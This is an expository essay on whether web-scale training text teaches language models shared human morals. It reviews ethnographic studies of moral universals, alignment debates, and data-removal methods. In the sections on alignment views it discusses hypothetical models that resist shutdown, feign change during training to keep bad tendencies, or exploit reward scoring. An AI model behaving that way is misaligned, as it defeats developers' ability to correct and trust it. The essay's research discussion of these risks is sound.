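# How redundantly web-scale text encodes widely shared human moral commitments

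## The question, the training text and the morals people share

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn by predicting the next word in trillions of words of text, most of it from the web. People praise and blame each other throughout that text, and a model trained on it learns moral judgements, such as "betraying a friend is wrong", along with grammar and geography. How many pages would we have to remove before a model trained on the rest no longer learned that judgement?

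Deleting every page that contains the sentence itself would probably change very little, because hardly anyone bothers to write it down. People express the judgement in other ways: in novels, advice columns, song lyrics and football forums, and in using "traitor" as an insult. Perhaps all of that counts, and one would have to delete a good part of written language to get rid of the lesson. Or perhaps most of those pages contribute next to nothing, and a modest number of explicit ones do the teaching. The two possibilities differ in redundancy, meaning the degree to which a model would still learn a judgement if much of the text supporting it were gone. (One way to put a number on it is to look for the smallest set of training examples whose removal changes a given answer, known as the answer's data support.)

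A highly redundant moral judgement will survive any ordinary choice about which pages to keep, even one meant to remove it. But if only a small subset of pages expresses the judgement, a filter built for an unrelated reason could remove it, and the developers might not notice until the model was in use.

### How a corpus becomes a model

The pretraining corpus is the large collection of text on which a model first learns. Building one starts with a crawl, in which software follows links from page to page and saves what it finds. Many developers begin with snapshots from Common Crawl, a non-profit that archives the public web, and add books, scientific papers, computer code and reference works. A raw web page is largely menus, adverts and formatting code, so another program extracts the running text.

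Much of what remains is repetition. Licence agreements, news-agency stories and passages of scripture appear on thousands of sites, and a model trained on the same passage too many times starts to memorise it. Deduplication removes the copies. For exact copies, a program computes a short fingerprint of each document and keeps one document per fingerprint. For near copies, it cuts each document into short overlapping runs of words, estimates what fraction of those runs two documents share, and drops one of the documents if the fraction is high. Neither method removes text that makes the same point in different words. Two novels in which a traitor loses all his friends share hardly any runs of words, so both stay in the corpus.

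Filtering removes text by its kind or quality. Simple rules drop pages that are in the wrong language, consist of keyword lists, or contain words from a blocklist. Developers also train small classifiers, for instance to tell encyclopaedia articles and textbooks from random web pages, then score every page in the corpus and keep those with high scores. Other classifiers detect pornography, abuse or dangerous instructions. Quality filters seldom target moral content, but they can still change it. For example, a filter that favours textbooks removes gossip, much of which is about people letting each other down.

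Then comes pretraining. At each position in the text the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the token which really came next becomes more probable. In symbols, training lowers the sum of

−log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

over all positions t, where xₜ is the token at position t and p is the probability the model gave it. Right and wrong appear nowhere in that expression. Moral judgement enters only where it helps prediction. Take a story that runs "He sold his best friend's secret to a newspaper, and when the others found out, they". A model that has learned how people treat betrayal will put more probability on the words that follow than a model that has not.

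Pretraining yields a base model, which continues text and has no settled character. Given the opening of a villain's speech, it will continue as the villain. Many developers end pretraining with a shorter stage, called midtraining, on selected, higher-quality text. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. Developers first train it to imitate example answers. They then have it produce its own answers and reward the better ones, using scores from human raters, other models that apply written principles, or automatic checks such as whether a program runs. An assistant's default values are those it shows in its answers and actions when no instruction asks for particular values, and they reflect every stage of training. If an assistant condemns betrayal, that is weak evidence about what it learned from web text, since it may have learned to do so from the example answers.

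### From moral words to moral conduct

"The model knows that betrayal is wrong" can mean several things, and a good deal of confusion comes from sliding between them.

Saying that a model has learned a moral commitment may mean that it has the vocabulary and uses "traitor", "loyal" and "let down" where a competent speaker would. A model can get quite far with this by learning which words tend to appear together. Knowing what people judge wrong requires more. A model with this knowledge can predict how people will react to a story that contains no moral words, and perhaps how reactions would differ between a village in Greece and an office in Seoul. Endorsement is the verdict the model gives when someone asks whether an act was wrong. Conduct is what the model does when it acts. An AI agent with access to somebody's email might find that passing on a friend's confidence would finish the task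 faster, and whether it does so is separate from how it answers questions about right and wrong.

People can also have some of these levels without the others. A confidence trickster knows very well what his victims consider a betrayal, and relies on that knowledge to deceive them. The levels should separate more easily in a base model, because the training objective directly rewards vocabulary and knowledge. Predicting a villain's lines well requires as much moral knowledge as predicting a saint's. Endorsement and conduct also depend on which character the model is playing at that moment, so strong evidence that a corpus teaches moral knowledge many times over does not establish how the model will behave.

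### What nearly all societies judge good

Asking how redundantly text encodes shared morals assumes that some morals are shared, which philosophers have long disputed. John Locke wrote in 1690 that almost every rule of virtue was despised by whole societies somewhere. About sixty years later, David Hume thought people in all nations and ages had esteemed justice, courage and fidelity. *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse, 2019) examined the question using the anthropological record.

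They were testing a theory called morality-as-cooperation, according to which morals are solutions to the recurring problems of cooperating for mutual benefit. The theory takes its list of problems from game theory, the mathematics of situations where each party's best move depends on the others', and particularly from games that both sides can win. It predicts that people everywhere will call seven kinds of behaviour good: helping kin, helping one's group, returning favours and injuries, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed resources, and respecting prior possession. It allows exceptions only where one of these behaviours undermines some larger form of cooperation, as when thieves loyally work together to rob a bank.

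The evidence came from the Human Relations Area Files, an archive of ethnographies, which are detailed descriptions of societies, mostly by anthropologists who lived in them. Curry and colleagues used a stratified random sample of 60 societies from six regions of the world. Each society had at least 1,200 pages of reliable material and had been studied by at least one professional ethnographer who stayed for more than a year and had a working knowledge of the language. The sample yielded 3,460 paragraphs on ethics and norms, about 607,000 words in total, from 603 sources published between 1704 and 2009. Two of the researchers read every paragraph and marked whether it presented any of the seven behaviours as morally good or morally bad. A third reader, who did not know the hypothesis, coded the 1,426 paragraphs that the first two had found relevant.

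A usable judgement appeared in 761 paragraphs, which gave 962 observations. In 961 of them the cooperative behaviour was judged good. The exception concerned the Chuuk, among whom stealing openly could be admirable because it showed that the thief feared nobody, although seven other paragraphs about the Chuuk described respect for property.

The headline result of 961 out of 962 is more reliable than the readers' initial agreement suggests, because no two readers ever disagreed about whether a judgement was favourable or unfavourable. They disagreed only about whether a paragraph judged the behaviour at all. Their initial agreement was moderate (a kappa of 0.58, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). For dividing resources they barely agreed, with a kappa of 0.14, mostly because the third reader had counted any kind of sharing. The readers then settled their differences by discussion.

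The evidence is weaker on coverage. The average society had evidence for 4.4 of the seven values, and only nine societies had any for dividing disputed resources. A value is missing from the archive when no ethnographer happened to record it, and societies with more paragraphs tended to show more of the values (a correlation of 0.43), as we would expect if note-taking was patchy. The example of the betrayed friend involves two of the values, because the coding scheme put keeping up friendships under helping one's group, and trust under reciprocity. Researchers found those two values in 73 and 72 per cent of the societies, and found neither condemned in any.

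The seven leave out truth-telling and a general rule against hurting people, which many people would put near the top of such a list. Curry and colleagues leave truth-telling for later work. In a comment published with the study, the psychologist Paul Bloom remarked that if you walk up to someone anywhere in the world and punch them in the face, you will have a lot to answer for. Curry and colleagues replied that the wrongness of a blow depends on its setting, since people approve of punishment and self-defence. That seems right, but Bloom's example was an unprovoked punch, and they agree with him about that case.

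### Counting moral words in 256 societies

Reading paragraphs by hand is slow, which is why the first study stopped at 60 societies. Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024), in *Moral universals*, extended it with software that calculates what share of a text's words appear on given lists. They made a virtue list and a vice list for each of the seven values, fourteen in all. For example, the virtue list for reciprocity includes "reciprocated" and "kept her promise", and the vice list includes "renege" and "free riders". They applied these lists to 9,653 paragraphs about ethics from 256 societies, about 1.6 million words. Words for all seven values appeared in every region, and the differences between regions were statistically significant but small.

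The table compares the hand-coded results with the software's. Each percentage is the share of societies in which the value appeared. The software's figures for bravery also include generosity, so they are not directly comparable with the hand-coded ones.

| Behaviour | Hand-coded passages calling it good / bad | 60 societies, by hand | Same 60, by software | 196 further societies, by software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
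| Helping kin | 214 / 0 | 78% | 88% | 78% |
| Helping one's group | 127 / 0 | 73% | 95% | 88% |
| Reciprocating | 151 / 0 | 72% | 88% | 69% |
| Being brave | 101 / 0 | 53% | 92% | 78% |
| Respecting superiors | 133 / 0 | 58% | 92% | 81% |
| Dividing disputed resources | 17 / 0 | 15% | 58% | 43% |
| Respecting property | 218 / 1 | 90% | 85% | 76% |

Word counts greatly overestimate how often texts discuss a moral value. Human readers had found 138 paragraphs about family duty among the 2,436 in the original sample. The software flagged 579, but only about one in five (110) were correct. It also cannot distinguish "helping your family is good" from "helping your family is bad". Alfano and colleagues acknowledge this limit, citing Jesus's statement in Matthew's gospel that he has come to set a man against his father. Word counts can therefore show that a training corpus contains a lot of moral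 vocabulary without showing how many passages make a moral judgement, or whether they approve or disapprove.

The larger study covers more societies, but the claim that people everywhere approve of these behaviours still rests on the 60 that humans coded. Alfano and colleagues argue that because word counts hardly differ between the original societies and the 196 new ones, the software's errors and the true prevalence should be about equal in both groups. This inference is reasonable but somewhat uncertain, since the software's rates are 7 to 19 percentage points lower in the new societies. Their records may be thinner, as good coverage was a condition for entering the original sample.

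Spot checks turned up apparent exceptions. One ethnographer wrote that the !Kung San of southern Africa attach no value to fighting and treat their healers as heroes. The Bedouin took pride in stealing an enemy's cattle, and one ethnographer of the Pashtun reported that adults encouraged children to steal as a sign of self-reliance. Alfano and colleagues interpret such cases as competition between values, in which courage outweighed respect for property. The cattle case also shows how narrow the shared rule can be, since the coding scheme for the 60 societies defined respect for property as not stealing "from your group at least".

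The archive used in both studies consists mostly of English descriptions of other people's morals. It is good evidence of what people in many places condemn, but not of how much of that condemnation appears on the web, where some of these societies have written very little.

### Moral Foundations Theory

Much research on morality in text, including research on language models, starts from a different list, which comes from Moral Foundations Theory. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt and colleagues developed the theory in the 2000s. According to the theory, moral judgements come from intuitive concerns about care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity, which cultures and political camps share but weigh differently. Its questionnaire and dictionary of moral words make it easy to apply to surveys, tweets or chatbots.

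Critics of moral foundations theory mainly complain that no underlying principle generates its list of foundations. Curry and colleagues call the approach ad hoc and say it omits duties to family, reciprocity, bravery and property, and conflates reciprocity with fairness. Other critics objected that it left out equality. In response, a revised questionnaire split fairness into equality (the same for everyone) and proportionality (to each according to contribution), as PsyPost's *Decoding morality across cultures* reports. When it was tested across 19 nations, purity varied the most between cultures. A 2021 review, *Universality and Cultural Diversity in Moral Reasoning and Judgment*, objects in turn that Curry's own theory, morality-as-cooperation, neglects disgust, which moral foundations theory covers under purity. Curry and his co-authors reply that people moralise disgust only when it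 serves cooperation, as with the disposal of corpses, but concede that this still needs testing.

Which moral values a researcher lists affects how much agreement they will find. People seem divided when the list includes purity, but united when duties to kin replace it. The choice of list also affects studies of models, so a finding that a model's "moral foundations" shifted with its training data may concern only the judgements on which people already differ.

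### Whom the rules protect

The cattle raid suggests that people agree more about which acts are wrong than about who it is wrong to treat that way. Researchers study moral concern for others directly with the Moral Expansiveness Scale. People place each of 30 entities, including relatives, foreigners, animals, forests and murderers, in one of four rings, ranging from those they owe the most to those they owe nothing.

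A study in the *European Journal of Social Psychology* collected such rankings from university students in 41 cultural groups. According to Dolan (2026), in *Does a forest matter more than a foreigner?*, the broad order held across many societies, with family and friends at the top and violent criminals at the bottom, and it held best in nations culturally close to the United States. The order was less consistent in the middle, where only 21 of the 41 groups placed foreign citizens and political opponents above coral reefs and old-growth forests. Jaeger (2025), a moral psychologist at Tilburg University, likewise reported from 41 samples that the ranking of family over the wider ingroup replicated more often than the ranking of outsiders over the environment.

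Students are easy to recruit but unrepresentative. They are younger and better educated than most of their compatriots, and students from different countries probably resemble each other more than their grandparents do, so the sample may somewhat overstate the agreement at the top. The disagreement in the middle is harder to dismiss because it appeared despite that similarity. Individuals disagree as well as cultures, and Dolan reports that people often differ over whether distant humans deserve more concern than animals and the natural environment.

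### Four classes of moral case

We can use these findings to sort moral cases into classes. This matters because the support that text gives a judgement should differ greatly between classes.

Shared commitments are moral judgements that large majorities hold in nearly all societies studied, such as that betraying a friend is wrong, that parents should look after their children, and that people should repay their debts. Writing from almost any place or period tends to agree on them, so if redundancy is high anywhere, it should be high for these judgements.

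In other cases people share the values but rank them differently. Confucius held that a son should not report his father for stealing a sheep, while Xunzi, a later Confucian, held that a son should follow righteousness over his father. The philosopher David Wong cites both in his comment on the study by Curry and colleagues. They had the impression from their own archive that societies differed in whether family or group came first, and that keeping the peace sometimes took priority over the duty of revenge. The opening example becomes a case of this kind if the friend has committed a crime and the police ask where he is. A corpus can encode loyalty and justice equally well, while the ranking it conveys depends on which society wrote most of the text.

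Contested judgements are those on which societies, or people within one, disagree. Examples include the cases of the forest and the foreigner, much of sexual ethics, and many applications of fairness. The psychologists Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban, also commenting on the 60-society study, describe an experiment in which one player did three times as much work as the other. The player who did more work thought it fairer to split the earnings in proportion to work, while the other thought an equal split was fairer. A model's answers to questions like this will probably reflect the mix of views in its training text, and changing that mix could well change the answers.

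Finally, some questions are new, such as whether an AI assistant may report its user to the police, or whether it should let people switch it off halfway through a task. The ethnographies behind the 60-society study stop in 2009, and no custom they describe settles either question. The text that does address such questions is mostly recent, comes largely from science fiction and online argument about AI, and makes up a small share of any corpus. Older commitments apply to these cases only by analogy, and the analogies conflict, since a loyal friend and an honest witness would give different answers about calling the police.

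## Four views of how text holds shared morality

Few people have asked directly how much text a language model needs to learn that betraying a friend is wrong. Many more have argued about whether advanced AI will be safe, and their arguments imply claims about what models learn from text. Four positions recur. Some think shared morality is overdetermined, meaning that almost any large sample of human writing teaches it. Others think a model's behavior as an AI depends on the small part of the corpus that is about AI. Critics of web data argue that more text only repeats the morality of the people who write most. Some researchers who worry about AI risk argue that a model can learn everything about what people value without valuing any of it.

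### Overdetermined by human writing

The case for overdetermination starts from the training objective, which rewards moral understanding wherever it helps to predict the next word. A model cannot store every page, so it does better by learning something general that helps on many pages, and an understanding of approval and blame helps nearly everywhere that people write about people. If this is right, no particular page matters much. If every novel about a traitor were removed, the model could still learn about approval and blame from divorce petitions and the minutes of committee disputes.

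An abstract version of this argument predates ChatGPT. *Alignment By Default* (Wentworth, 2020) begins by imagining a molecule-by-molecule simulation of some people. The simulation would predict everything they did without any general understanding, so their values must be in it somewhere, but nobody could locate them, just as nobody could identify a tree from a list of atoms. Researchers have found that trained neural networks, by contrast, often represent trees in a simple way, such as the activity of a single artificial neuron, across a variety of designs and datasets.

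Wentworth's explanation is that "tree" is a natural abstraction, a summary that keeps the information relevant to things far away and discards the rest. For example, it discards the exact position of a molecule in the bark, which makes no predictable difference to anything far from the tree. A system with limited capacity will therefore tend to learn the summary, whichever examples it starts from. "Human" is a natural abstraction for the same reason, and Wentworth suggests that people have values in roughly the way trees have branching patterns. He gave a 70 per cent chance that a broad class of systems trained for prediction would end up with a simple internal representation of human values.

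He later added a qualification that most readers had missed. He was confident that the things people care about, such as trees, cars and other humans, are natural abstractions, but much less confident about the values themselves, which vary across cultures far more than the category of trees does. In the case of the betrayed friend, prediction should therefore teach a model what friends and secrets are, but we need a further argument to show that it also teaches the model that the betrayal was wrong.

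A long review of Wentworth's post argues that because people talk about right and wrong constantly, a model trained on language can learn from their moral judgments directly and doesn't have to infer them from behaviour. The reviewer did not find this very comforting, because people use moral words inconsistently and often for display. In the reviewer's view, an AI that pursued "human values" as the average YouTube video uses the phrase would be unpleasant to live with.

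Another reviewer restated the argument in terms of learning theory. Suppose a system has to learn to label actions as good or bad, and the full rule for doing so, V, takes a very long description, of length K(V). A system that starts from nothing will need a great many labelled examples, but one that already has a good predictive model of human life, M, only needs to learn the parts of V that M doesn't already supply. Describing those parts takes length K(V | M), which may be far shorter than K(V). If so, a system could learn V reliably from a corpus with rather few explicit moral statements, because most of the learning would come from text about everything else.

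Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope gave the most optimistic view in *AI is easy to control* (2023). They argue that values cannot be very complicated, because nearly everyone in a society shares them and children learn them within a few years. They conclude that a model should learn them early, well before it is capable of anything catastrophic. Pope had also argued, in *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, that training on human writing makes models more like humans, so we should not expect models to be scattered across the whole range of possible minds.

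The argument from children is weaker than it first appears. Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose*, attributes much of how children turn out to evolution, since they are born with drives to fit in and to imitate people they admire. Nobody knows in detail what those drives are. A child may have little to learn only because the rest is innate, in which case K(V | M) is small for a child for reasons that do not apply to a model. However, a model reads vastly more than any child hears.

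### Dependent on the text about AI

Even if the optimists are right that a model learns general morality from many examples of how decent people behave, those examples, such as novels about loyal friends, may have little influence on its prediction of what an AI would do. When a developer tells a base model that it is an AI assistant, the model continues the text in that character, and the most relevant guide to how an AI behaves is what people have written about AIs. That includes HAL 9000, the computer that kills astronauts in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and a growing technical literature on how AI systems might deceive their makers.

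The best-known statement of this worry is *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (2025) by Alexander Turner, a Google DeepMind researcher who posts as TurnTrout. He argued that training a powerful model to predict a blog post about how powerful models will have bad goals makes it more likely to adopt bad goals. If so, the people most worried about AI would have helped cause what they feared by writing about it.

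*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) makes the idea more precise by defining the alignment prior as the distribution of good and bad conduct a base model produces when asked to play a given character, or P(conduct | character). The same model can put nearly all its probability on decent conduct when the character is a village doctor and much less when the character is an AI. The proposed mechanism is out-of-context learning, in which a model applies a statement from its training data in a very different context. For example, a model trained on many claims that AIs resist being switched off might resist even when nobody has mentioned the idea.

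Developers often treat pretraining as producing neutral material, which later training then shapes. Tice and colleagues think this is a mistake, because most of a model's data and computation go into pretraining, and earlier research suggests that models tend to drift back towards what they learned there. They also worry about the start of post-training. If a model begins with bad tendencies and recognises that developers are training it, it might pretend to have changed in order to keep them. A better starting point should make that less likely. (They trained models on varying amounts of text about AI and found that it did change the models' choices.)

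Tice and colleagues favour adding better examples over deleting the gloomy text. A model trained without any text about AIs in high-stakes situations would not learn about the temptations involved. Their documents often describe an AI that considers the harmful option and rejects it. On this account, the small subset influences a model partly through what it lacks, so a study that only removes text could miss some of that influence.

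Turner's post drew several objections. Bronson Schoen's concerned one of Turner's own examples, in which a model wrote that it would prefer to keep running. An influence function, which estimates which training texts most affected an output, had traced that answer to a script about HAL 9000. Schoen noted that the next text on the list was about a man dying of thirst who meets a snake. That story doesn't involve AI, but it is also about wanting to stay alive. If models learn self-preservation from any story about a creature in danger, deleting the science fiction will not remove it. This applies the overdetermination argument to a motive developers don't want models to have.

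Raemon, a commenter, expected a sufficiently capable AI to rediscover deception regardless of what its developers had filtered out. Turner replied that he was not trying to keep deception secret. Training a model on more mathematics than code, for example, changes what the model is inclined to do without hiding the existence of code. This seems a fair answer for present systems. Raemon largely agreed about present systems but doubted that they matter much.

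Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI risks, asked Turner to make clear that people should keep discussing the dangers. Turner added a note saying so, and remarked that self-censorship would hardly make a difference among trillions of other tokens. So text about AI is a small part of the corpus, but there is still too much of it for one author's silence to change it. Turner has also called the effect "pretty hypothetical", according to Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*.

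### One population's morality, repeated

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, argues that agreement across a hundred million web pages may be better evidence of who had an internet connection, spare time and a reason to write than of what humanity thinks. Some people have no internet access, and harassment drives others off the large platforms. Developers then collect text in ways that favour particular groups among those who remain. OpenAI, for example, chose pages for its early model GPT-2 by following links from the forum Reddit, whose American users were about two-thirds men and mostly under 30. Finally, filtering with a blocklist of sexual words can remove pages where gay and transgender people discuss their own lives. Collecting more pages in the same way does not correct these biases.

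In *Which Humans?* (2023), Mohammad Atari and colleagues point out that researchers who report that a model answers "like a human" usually mean like people from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. These people are unusual by world standards on many psychological measures.

Survey statistics offers a way to express the problem. Suppose n people answer a question, and any two of their answers have a correlation of ρ because the people share a background. Their answers are then worth only

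n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent answers as evidence about the wider population. As n grows, this approaches 1/ρ. With a correlation of just 0.01, a billion pages would be worth about a hundred independent witnesses. Nobody has measured ρ for moral judgements on the web, so the number is only an illustration, but it shows how little extra volume can add.

We have to discount similar pages when we infer what humanity believes, but in training, a billion similar pages are still a billion examples. A corpus can therefore support a local judgement as redundantly as a universal one, and a model trained on it may be equally confident about both.

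This matters least for shared commitments. Curry and colleagues found people in many kinds of society approving of loyalty and of returning favours, and any population that holds these commitments will teach them equally well. It matters more where societies rank values differently or disagree about whom the rules protect. English-speaking writers could nearly all agree on whether a son should report his father to the police, and we would still know little about what people elsewhere think.

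### Known but not adopted

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned about advanced AI, accept much of the case for overdetermination but think it settles very little. In *Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"*, a reply to Belrose and Pope, Soares (2023) wrote that AI's ability to figure out what humans want was "never under dispute", and that the hard part is getting it to care.

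Their argument rests on a difference between beliefs and preferences. Training corrects a model's false beliefs about people because they lead to bad predictions, but it doesn't correct the model's preferences in this way. A system that cares nothing for human welfare can predict an eclipse, or a betrayed man's reaction, as well as one that cares a great deal. MIRI's 2017 technical agenda gives the example of humans, who have worked out that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction but have not come to abhor contraceptives as a result.

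A developer can train a model until its answers look right, but many motives would produce those answers. The model might care about people, about approval, or about something stranger that happened to coincide with both during training. Soares expects such motives to lead to different behavior once a system becomes more capable and has new options. He imagines an AI trained to reproduce the thinking of the mathematician John von Neumann. It might do so perfectly and then conclude, as von Neumann would in its position, that it is evidently not human, that alien beings are trying to use it, and that it should work out what it wants before helping them. An AI that copies a good person's way of thinking may not reach that person's conclusions if it has different motives.

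Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, argued in *Value is Fragile* (2009) that an AI with values close to ours could still be disastrous. For example, an AI that shared every human value except our dislike of boredom might fill the future with a single excellent experience, repeated forever. The researcher Katja Grace has objected that such examples are very particular ways of differing slightly from human values. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* also resists Yudkowsky's conclusion, pointing out that image classifiers make mistakes no human would make and can still be reliable enough to use. But the essay considers it extremely dangerous to depend on strange motives in AIs that are smarter than we are.

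In the podcast interview *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith defines a model's values as the criteria that determine which plans it pursues. A model's statements need not reflect those criteria, since developers can train it to output more or less anything. By this definition, a model's verdict that betrayal is wrong is evidence about its values only if its verdicts are connected to its plans.

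After GPT-4 gave sensible answers to moral questions in 2023, people argued about whether MIRI should have become more optimistic. *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (Barnett, 2023) argued that it should have. Barnett accepted that MIRI had never expected AI to be ignorant of human values, but he pointed out that its researchers had described two difficulties: writing down a function that ranks outcomes as humans would, and getting an AI to pursue it. Soares had illustrated the first in a 2017 talk with Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom, which floods the room because Mickey's instructions leave out most of what he cares about. GPT-4 could tell good outcomes from bad about as well as an ordinary person, and anybody could ask it to, so Barnett concluded that the first difficulty had turned out much easier than MIRI expected.

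The dispute is partly about an older essay by MIRI's Rob Bensinger, *The genie knows, but doesn't care*, whose title became a slogan for the position. Barnett reads it as a warning about an AI that understands what its programmers meant but pursues exactly the goal they wrote. Language models have no such hand-written goal, so the essay applies to them less directly than the slogan suggests. Bensinger has acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky did not foresee AI becoming so good at language so early, and that this changed some of their expectations. Neither side thinks GPT-4's answers prove that it cares about what people want.

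In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, a series of short forum posts, Barnett acknowledges that a model might merely predict human morality, but he finds it more plausible that its good conduct generalises in the ordinary way, as we would expect of a person. Pope goes further in his reply to Soares, who he says misread his essay with Belrose. He says they meant that human values are easy to connect to decisions, as well as easy to know, so a model that gradually becomes more capable would become aligned before it became dangerous. Pope also rejects comparisons with evolution, arguing that its results are explained by peculiarities that machine learning lacks.

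"Knowing" and "caring" may also not be separate in a base model. Byrnes points out that human brains have distinct machinery for expectations and desires, while a pure text predictor outputs the word it expects. There is no obvious difference between its expecting the next word to be "sorry" and its wanting that. This does not reassure Byrnes, because he expects the most powerful future systems to learn more like brains do, which would fully restore the distinction.

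### Which of these can be true together

Much of the disagreement disappears once we separate what a model knows from how it acts. Wentworth, for example, holds both the overdetermination view and something close to MIRI's. He gave a 70 per cent chance that a model would represent human values, but only a 10 to 20 per cent chance that later training would make use of that representation. Multiplying the two gives 7 to 14 per cent, which fits his overall estimate of about 10.

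The figure is low because any data about what humans want is only a proxy for what they want. Raters, for example, reward answers that look good to them. Wentworth hoped that it might be easier for a system to use the values it had already represented than to work out how the raters behave. That would require ratings accurate enough to point to the right values but too noisy to reveal the raters' habits, and he was not sure that any data could be both.

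Tice and colleagues' position is also compatible with overdetermination, if overdetermination is a claim about general moral knowledge. A model could learn from text throughout a corpus that betrayal is wrong, and still learn from a few passages that AIs betray people. Critics of web data can accept both claims, but would add that some of the moral views repeated throughout the corpus belong to particular societies.

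The real conflicts are about how models will behave. Belrose and Pope expect general human values to guide a model's decisions because they are so easy to learn, whereas Turner fears that stories about machines will outweigh them. MIRI's view is also in tension with Turner's. Better text about AIs should improve a model's conduct if that conduct comes from the character it is playing, but may only make it play a better character if it has goals of its own underneath. The AI researcher Owain Evans guesses that the character matters more. In Zershaaneh Qureshi's summary of his position, most sophisticated action by models comes from such characters, with no alien agent hidden underneath. Evans thinks reward hacking, where a model exploits flaws in how developers score it, may be an exception, because the desire for a high score may not be fully part of the assistant's character.

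### Where they part, and what would embarrass them

People who disagree about redundancy are often counting different things. One could count copies of a sentence, differently worded statements of a judgement, independent communities that hold it, or all the text that becomes easier to predict once a model understands it. Believers in overdetermination need the last count, which is the broadest, while critics of web data care about independent communities. The disagreement is partly about definitions, but the counts could still weaken either position. If explicit moral judgements turned out to be rare, and most were copies of a few popular texts, overdetermination would depend entirely on the claim that morally neutral text teaches morals, which would need its own evidence. If the judgements were common and came from many communities with little contact, the critics' case would be weaker.

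Removing text and retraining is a more direct test. If shared morality is overdetermined, deleting any modest part of a corpus should not change the model's verdict on betrayal, and deleting a large part should weaken its moral judgement only about as much as its other abilities. A small deletion that reversed the verdict but left the model's grammar and geography intact would count against that view. Turner's hypothesis concerns how a model acts as an AI, so a stable verdict on betrayal would not count against it. It would count against his hypothesis if a model's conduct as an AI stayed the same after developers removed the text about AIs or replaced it with text of the opposite tendency. Removal and addition should also be considered separately, because a judgement might survive the loss of half its supporting text and still change when a small amount of contradictory text is added.

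Agreement or disagreement between separate bodies of text matters most to the critics of web data. If volume mainly reflects who writes, models trained on different languages or centuries should disagree, even on matters that today's English-language web treats as obvious. Close agreement on contested judgements would count against the critics. Disagreement on those judgements would do little to weaken the other views, but disagreement about whether to betray friends or neglect one's children would be a serious problem for overdetermination. Agreement is strong evidence only if the bodies of text are really separate, since translations, shared scriptures and borrowed news stories could make models agree by giving them the same material to learn from.

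Whether moral knowledge determines conduct is the hardest point to test. Belrose and Pope's view would be much less plausible if models with excellent moral judgement regularly acted against it when doing so was useful and nobody seemed to be watching. It is less clear what would count against MIRI's view. Soares compares good behaviour in present systems to squirrels' failure to invent birth control. A theory that much cleverer squirrels would invent it does not predict that today's squirrels will. The comparison is reasonable, but it means that good conduct by today's models can hardly count against his view, while bad conduct would seem to support it. A fairer test would be to change a model's moral judgement on some matter and check whether its plans changed too. If they reliably did, even in situations unlike any in its training and where acting otherwise would be advantageous, it would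 be much harder to argue that models merely know what we value.

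## Testing a judgement by removing the data behind it

To test whether a model's moral judgements are overdetermined, we need a quantity that is large if they are and small if they rest on a few documents. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, defined one for image classifiers: data support, the smallest set of training examples whose removal changes a given answer. In symbols, let S be the training set, x a question, and m(x; S′) the margin by which a model trained on S′ prefers the original answer to its closest rival. Then

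support(x) = the smallest R ⊂ S for which E[m(x; S \ R)] < 0

Here S \ R is what remains of S after removing R, and E is an average over several training runs, since two runs on the same data can give different answers. For a base model and a story about a betrayed friend, the margin could be log p("wrong") − log p("fine"), where each word is a possible continuation of "What he did was".

The result depends heavily on how we choose what to remove. Random removal deletes documents regardless of their content, while targeted removal deletes the ones that most support the answer. Data support is the smallest number of targeted deletions that would change the answer. We can also keep the supporting documents and add text that contradicts them, such as stories praising traitors.

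### A corpus that votes

Suppose each document counts as one vote on whether betraying a friend is wrong, and the model adopts the majority view. In one corpus, 900,000 documents condemn betrayal and 100,000 approve of it. In a smaller corpus, 600 condemn it and 500 approve.

| Votes for / against the verdict | Targeted deletions that flip it | Contrary documents to add | Documents to rewrite | Chance that deleting a random half flips it |
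|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900,000 / 100,000 | 800,001 | 800,001 | 400,001 | practically zero |
| 600 / 500 | 101 | 101 | 51 | about 1 in 1,000 |

Deleting a random half of the small corpus leaves about 300 votes against 250. That lead of 50 has a standard deviation of about 17 across random draws, so reversing it would take a deviation of about three standard deviations. A researcher who deleted half of each corpus at random would almost certainly find both verdicts unchanged, and would not discover that 101 well-chosen deletions could reverse the verdict of the small corpus.

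Random removal begins to distinguish the fragile verdict from the robust one only when very little data is left. If we kept 5 per cent of each corpus, the fragile verdict would flip in about one draw in four, and the robust one would still never flip. But a language model trained on 5 per cent of its data is worse at nearly everything, so the flip would be hard to interpret.

Some real documents affect a model's answer far more than others. Duplicates also complicate the count, because removing a thousand copies of one sermon means deleting a thousand documents but identifying only one text. Finding the data support of a real model's answer therefore requires an estimate of how much each document contributes.

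### Guided search with image classifiers

Nobody can find data support by trying every subset, because even a modest training set has far too many. Ilyas and colleagues used predictions to narrow the search. They worked with CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs of ten kinds of object, which has 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. For their main analysis they trained 300,000 small neural networks, each on a random half of the training images, and recorded every network's margin on every test image. Then, for each test image, they fitted the equation

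m(x; S′) ≈ θ₀ + Σ θᵢ, summed over the training images i in S′

They called this equation a datamodel. The weight θᵢ estimates how much image i adds to the margin when it is in the training set. A datamodel is therefore like the voting example, but with unequal votes. When the researchers removed chosen sets of images and retrained, the predicted and actual changes in margin had a correlation of 0.96.

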